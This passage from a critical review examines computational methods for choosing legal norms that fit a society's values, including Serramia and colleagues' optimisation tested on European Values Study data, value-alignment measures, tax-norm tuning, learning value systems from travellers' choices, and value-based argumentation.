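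The revised method still adds up scores across norms, so several mediocre norms can together outscore a better one. In the seven-norm example, free movement has a relevance of 2 and safety has a relevance of 1, as before. If the safety duties are neutral towards free movement, three of them together still outscore n1 by 3 to 2.

### A trial on European survey data

Serramia and colleagues illustrate the method with the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey repeated every nine years. They choose three countries (Sweden, the Czech Republic and Albania), two values (religion and permissiveness) and two legal questions (adoption by same-sex couples, and divorce when it is justified). For each question, one candidate norm permits the action and another prohibits it.

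To weigh the values, they split respondents into those who called religion important in their lives and those who didn't. They used the first group's share as the relevance of religion and the second group's share as the relevance of permissiveness. This assumes that anyone who finds religion important ranks it above permissiveness, and that everyone else ranks it below.

They based the judgements on survey answers about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified, which they rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They took the judgement of religion from religious respondents' answers and the judgement of permissiveness from the other respondents' answers. The survey had no questions about skipping either action, so they set α⁻ to the opposite of α⁺. Setting α⁻ to zero instead would halve every score without changing any recommendation.

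In Sweden, 31% of respondents called religion important. They rated adoption at 0.44 and the others rated it at 0.61, so permitting adoption scores 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56, and prohibiting it scores −0.56.

| Country | Religion important | Adoption: religious / others | Divorce: religious / others | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.44 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
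| Czech Republic | 22% | −0.09 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Albania | 72% | −0.64 / −0.58 | −0.33 / −0.18 | −0.62 | −0.29 |

The method recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

The values have very little effect on this calculation. If the judgements are group averages, as they appear to be, weighting each one by the group's share of respondents just gives the national average, and splitting people by height would produce the same scores. The two groups fall on opposite sides of zero in only one of the six cases, Czech adoption, so the ranking of the values could have changed only that recommendation. In Albania, the judgement of adoption under "permissiveness" is also negative, at −0.58, which makes sense as the opinion of less religious Albanians but hardly as a judgement based on permissiveness.

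The survey questions also don't closely match the laws. Albania's score on divorce corresponds to an average answer of about 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The method turns this into a ban on divorce even when it is justified, though a respondent who thinks divorce is seldom justified has not said they want such a ban.

### Majority values without rights

Serramia and colleagues present the survey as a proof of concept and conclude that it finds the norms that best fit the participants' values in each country. By that standard, a ban on adoption by same-sex couples counts as value-aligned wherever enough people disapprove of them as parents. The couples affect the result only as a few respondents among many. In the Czech Republic, permission depends on a score of 0.07, so a shift of about 0.15 points on the five-point survey scale would change it to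 a prohibition.

This is a serious problem for a tool meant to advise lawmakers, because protecting minorities from majority disapproval is one of the main purposes of legal rights. An authority could easily build rights into the optimisation by leaving the two prohibitions off the list of candidates, or by fixing the variable for permitting adoption at 1, as the 2017 manuscript did with existing law. It would have to justify that decision on grounds other than the survey scores. Adding equality as another value would protect people less, since other values could outweigh it in the sum. The qualitative method would protect equality if the society ranked it first, but the majority would still decide the ranking.

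The authors concede part of this, describing the 2023 approach as "inherently utilitarian". They mention two standard criticisms, that nobody may be able to quantify how good a norm is for a value and that effects on values may not be all that matters when choosing norms. They do not discuss rights. In *Value-aligned AI*, the group had said that its quantitative method was not a strict implementation of consequentialist ethics, because its scores come from values and preferences over them. The scores do come from these, but because the method adds up support and picks the largest total, it is still open to the objection that a large enough total can override anyone's claims.

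Serramia and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume the authority already knows the society's value system, and that identifying that system is an open problem. The authority must supply the candidate norms too. Where norms or values emerge without a designer in control, the method can only measure how well the norms and values fit together.

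## Where the method stands among explicit models of values and norms

The method of Serramia and colleagues is symbolic. People write down the values, norms and preferences, and anyone can inspect them. An official who doubts a recommendation can look up the support rate for a passport check and dispute it. In reward learning, a program infers a numerical reward from what people do or which options they prefer, as when developers fine-tune language models on human feedback. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, note that such methods typically mix preferences with goals and have no intermediate layer that represents values. An official therefore could not look up how much weight safety was given.

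A symbolic model works only if someone supplies its inputs. Serramia and colleagues rely on the authority for these, and they assume, without modelling it, that people follow the norms the authority enacts. Other researchers who represent values explicitly have tried to calculate how far norms support values, to learn value systems, or to model how agents behave.

### Measuring how far a norm supports a value

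In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) object that the 2018 paper does not formally define a value or explain how to assess how much a norm supports one. They calculate this support from the norm's consequences. The 2023 promotion function instead derives support rates from judgements of actions, which the authority still has to supply.

They model the world as a set of states that actions connect. A value is an agent's preference between states: a number from −1 to 1 for how much the agent prefers the state after an action to the state before it, as far as that value is concerned. A norm changes where actions lead. Under a 20% income tax, for example, a salary of 100 adds only 80 to what someone owns. The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference per step:

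alignment = (sum of the preferences over every step of every path possible under the norm) / (total number of steps)

There are usually too many paths to list, so the method samples some at random and cuts them off at a fixed length.

The example in the paper is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each game, both players get 6 if they cooperate and 3 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. The candidate norms are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. Sierra and colleagues simulated 20,000 series of ten games for several definitions of equality and several ways of playing. For an agent who wants both players to have equal totals, the progressive tax aligns best if one player always makes the same move and the other plays at random. If both play at random, the three norms tie. An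 agent who wants equality only when they lose nothing by it is indifferent between the norms in most cases, but favours the progressive tax when the other player always defects. How far a norm supports a value therefore depends on how people behave under it, which a single support rate can't represent.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the measure for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. In its driving example, a norm to always drive slowly has an alignment of 0 with safety, because the car starts out safe and stays safe. A norm that left a dangerous car dangerous would also get 0. An authority that wanted to use alignment as a support rate would therefore have to subtract the alignment of the same world without the norm, and could halve the difference to keep it between −1 and 1, as a support rate must be. Barez and Torr acknowledge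 that the formalism still lacks empirical validation, and suggest trying it on European Values data, the kind of survey data that Serramia and colleagues used in the same year.

### Tuning norms instead of selecting them

Sierra and colleagues leave open how to find the set of norms with the best alignment. Montes and Sierra (2021) take up a version of that question in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*. They call the approach of Serramia and colleagues "somewhat opposite of ours". Serramia and colleagues choose among finished norms, whereas Montes and Sierra fix the list of norms and search for the best numbers to put in them, such as a tax rate or a fine.

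Their experiment simulates 200 people with random starting wealth between 0 and 100, divided into five equal groups from poorest to richest. Four norms set the tax rate for each group, each group's share of the common fund, the chance of catching a tax evader (at most 50%) and the extra fine for those caught. Ten of the 200 always try to evade tax. The fund earns 5% before the authority pays it all back, and the cycle repeats ten times.

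Alignment with equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. Alignment with fairness reaches its maximum of 1 when all the evaders end up in the poorest group. Montes and Sierra ran a genetic algorithm separately for each value and scored the settings over 500 simulated runs. A genetic algorithm repeatedly recombines the best settings found so far.

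| | Optimised for equality | Optimised for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group | 20%, 22%, 19%, 26%, 13% | 2%, 23%, 42%, 24%, 9% |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% |
| Extra fine | 61% | 56% |
| Alignment with equality | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Alignment with fairness | −0.28 | 0.93 |

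Under the fairness settings, about 97% of evaders end up in the poorest group, compared with 36% under the equality settings. But that group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so it always includes at least 30 law-abiding people. The whole group shares 2% of the fund, and the definition of fairness does not cover what happens to its law-abiding members. When alignment is measured, the authority no longer has to guess a norm's effects, but it still has to choose a formula for the value.

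Montes and Sierra also use the Shapley value from game theory to calculate how much each norm contributes. It averages the improvement each norm brings when the norms are added one at a time, over every possible order. The tax norm contributes 0.50 of the 0.62 total gain in equality but only 0.19 to fairness, where the other three norms contribute between 0.41 and 0.46 each. On its own, the tax norm would work against fairness, because evaders would get a share of the fund without paying in. A fine has no effect unless there is a tax to evade and some chance of getting caught.

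Serramia and colleagues' scoring can't represent norms whose effect on a value depends on which other norms are enacted, because each norm's value support is fixed. This simplification keeps their objective linear and lets a solver handle thousands of norms.

*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) uses evolutionary algorithms to search over two or five values at once in a similar tax model. The search produces a set of trade-offs in which no value can improve without another getting worse, and the simulated citizens vote on which to adopt. One solution scores 0.80 for fairness and 0.86 for equality, which Riad and colleagues consider better than Montes and Sierra's results. However, its catch rate is 92%, above the 50% cap in both models, and its shares of the fund add up to 276%. Unless the program rescales these numbers before using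 them, the two studies solved different problems.

### Finding out what a society values

Value aggregation combines the value systems of individuals into one that represents the group. One technique, ℓp-regression, picks the shared weights that differ least from the individual ones. At p = 1 it minimises the sum of the differences, so a large majority determines the result, while a higher p gives more influence to the people who disagree most. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that learning methods for aggregation require too much of participants, who must rate numerically how well every possible decision fits every value. They add that a single value system can misrepresent a diverse society.

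Their 2025 method learns several value systems from people's choices. The data come from 388 travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway, and left comfort undefined in the 28% of cases where neither route did.

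A neural network learns to rate routes on each of three values, and each group of travellers has its own weights for those values. The algorithm places every traveller in the group whose weights best predict their choices, adjusts each group's weights to better fit its members' choices, and repeats. An outer loop randomly alters good solutions so that the search doesn't get stuck.

With a single group, the learned weights matched 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average, and almost all the weight was on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the network exploited cases where they had left comfort undefined, so the comfort score may partly measure something else. With three groups, the average match rose to 84.5%.

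| Travellers in group | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups make some sense, because business travellers made up 23% of the time-minded group but 9% of the sample, and the algorithm had no information about trip purpose. But part of the gain in accuracy is automatic, because travellers join whichever group fits their choices best. The researchers' score, which rises with accuracy and with clearer differences between groups, was highest for two groups. They preferred three because two groups matched only 81.5% of choices, barely more than a single group did.

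These figures also show how much the result depends on the aggregation method. If every traveller has their group's weights, the authority's single weight for cost is 0.05 at p = 1, 0.13 at p = 2 (the average) and about 0.47 if only the largest disagreement counts. Choosing p therefore means deciding how much a minority should matter.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) deals with sequences of decisions. Its program learns a separate reward function for each value from experts' comparisons of how well different courses of action serve that value. It then looks for the weights on these values that best explain a particular agent's choices. The paper tests the method in two simulations. In a firefighting scenario, the main difficulty is learning what the values mean in practice. In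 a road network modelled on Shanghai's, correlations between the values make an agent's weights harder to identify. The method assumes that all agents understand the values in a similar way and choose rationally.

The 2026 paper cites the work of Serramia and colleagues as a prominent example of selecting norms for a given value system, but neither study selects norms. The learned weights play the same role as value utilities, but an authority couldn't use them directly to select norms, because they depend on the units in which each value is measured. In one example from the 2026 paper, a driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. If efficiency is measured in hours, switching to minutes changes its weight to 1/30 without changing any of the driver's choices. Sustainability then appears more important than efficiency, which reverses the ranking that the qualitative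 method needs.

The authority would also need support rates on the same scale, but support rates describe norms, and the learned functions rate routes and courses of action. It could obtain support rates by simulating how people act under each norm and scoring the results with the learned functions, but it would then face the problem of predicting behaviour again.

### Whether people follow the norms

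The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon and co-authors developed value-based argumentation, in which an agent can decide for itself whether to follow a norm. The agent has a model of the possible actions, the values that each action promotes or demotes, and its own ranking of those values. Each effect on a value is an argument for or against an action. A counterargument succeeds unless the argument it attacks is based on a value the agent ranks higher, and the agent picks an action that it can still justify.

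Suppose a parked van blocks the road in a country where people drive on the left. Moving into the right-hand lane breaks the keep-left rule but lets the driver make progress. If a car is coming the other way, safety is an argument against moving over, and a driver who ranks safety above progress waits. Once the road is clear, that argument no longer applies and the driver overtakes the van. A support rate for the rule is calculated on the assumption that drivers keep left, but sensible drivers break the rule on most journeys.

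Agents in *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) may also break norms. They decide with whom to share a user's location, considering the values of both the user and the user's companions. The decision rule balances the total shortfall across everyone's values against the largest single shortfall. In one example, Frank wants to announce publicly that he is in Times Square, but his uncle Harold is with him and cares about privacy. A public post has a smaller total shortfall than telling only Frank's mother (4.5 compared with 5), but its largest single shortfall is greater (4 compared with 2). The agent therefore tells only the mother.

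Ajmeri and colleagues tested the rule on 580 simulated agents with preferences taken from a survey of 58 students. The worst experience in an interaction averaged −0.57, compared with −1.15 under majority voting, and the average experience was also slightly better (1.31 compared with 1.28). The 2018 objective does not similarly protect the person who does worst, because it uses a single value system for the whole society.

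Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) propose in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* that agents choose norms themselves. They criticise models that treat values as labels that programmers attach to options. The criticism applies to the 2018 program, which would return the same norms if the authority renamed "safety" to "comfort". Each agent would instead turn a value into a measurable goal, such as a low Gini index, and work out or simulate a norm's effects. The agents would then settle on norms by voting, argument or negotiation. The paper sets out a research direction and includes no experiment.

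Simulations like these need their own assumptions about behaviour. Sierra and colleagues treat every transition as equally likely. In Montes and Sierra's tax model, the same ten people evade taxes whatever the fine, so the fine punishes evaders without deterring anyone, although they note that the model could include agents who decide whether to comply. None of these studies enacted a norm among real people and measured the effects.

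The 2018 objective also gives an authority a reason to neglect enforcement, because better enforcement raises a norm's cost but not its value support. Suppose an authority records two versions of a duty to fill in a customs form as substitutable, one with spot checks and one without. Both oblige people to do the same thing, so even the 2023 promotion function would give them the same support rates. If everything else is equal and cost has any weight, the program selects the version without checks, even if hardly anyone would fill in the form.

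The authority could correct for this by multiplying each support rate by the share of people it expects to comply. If 90% would fill in the form with checks and 20% without, a support rate of 0.5 becomes 0.45 with checks and 0.1 without, and the solver can then trade off the difference against the cost of the checks. This assumes that people who ignore the norm act as they would have without it. The authority would have to estimate compliance from trials or from experience with similar rules.
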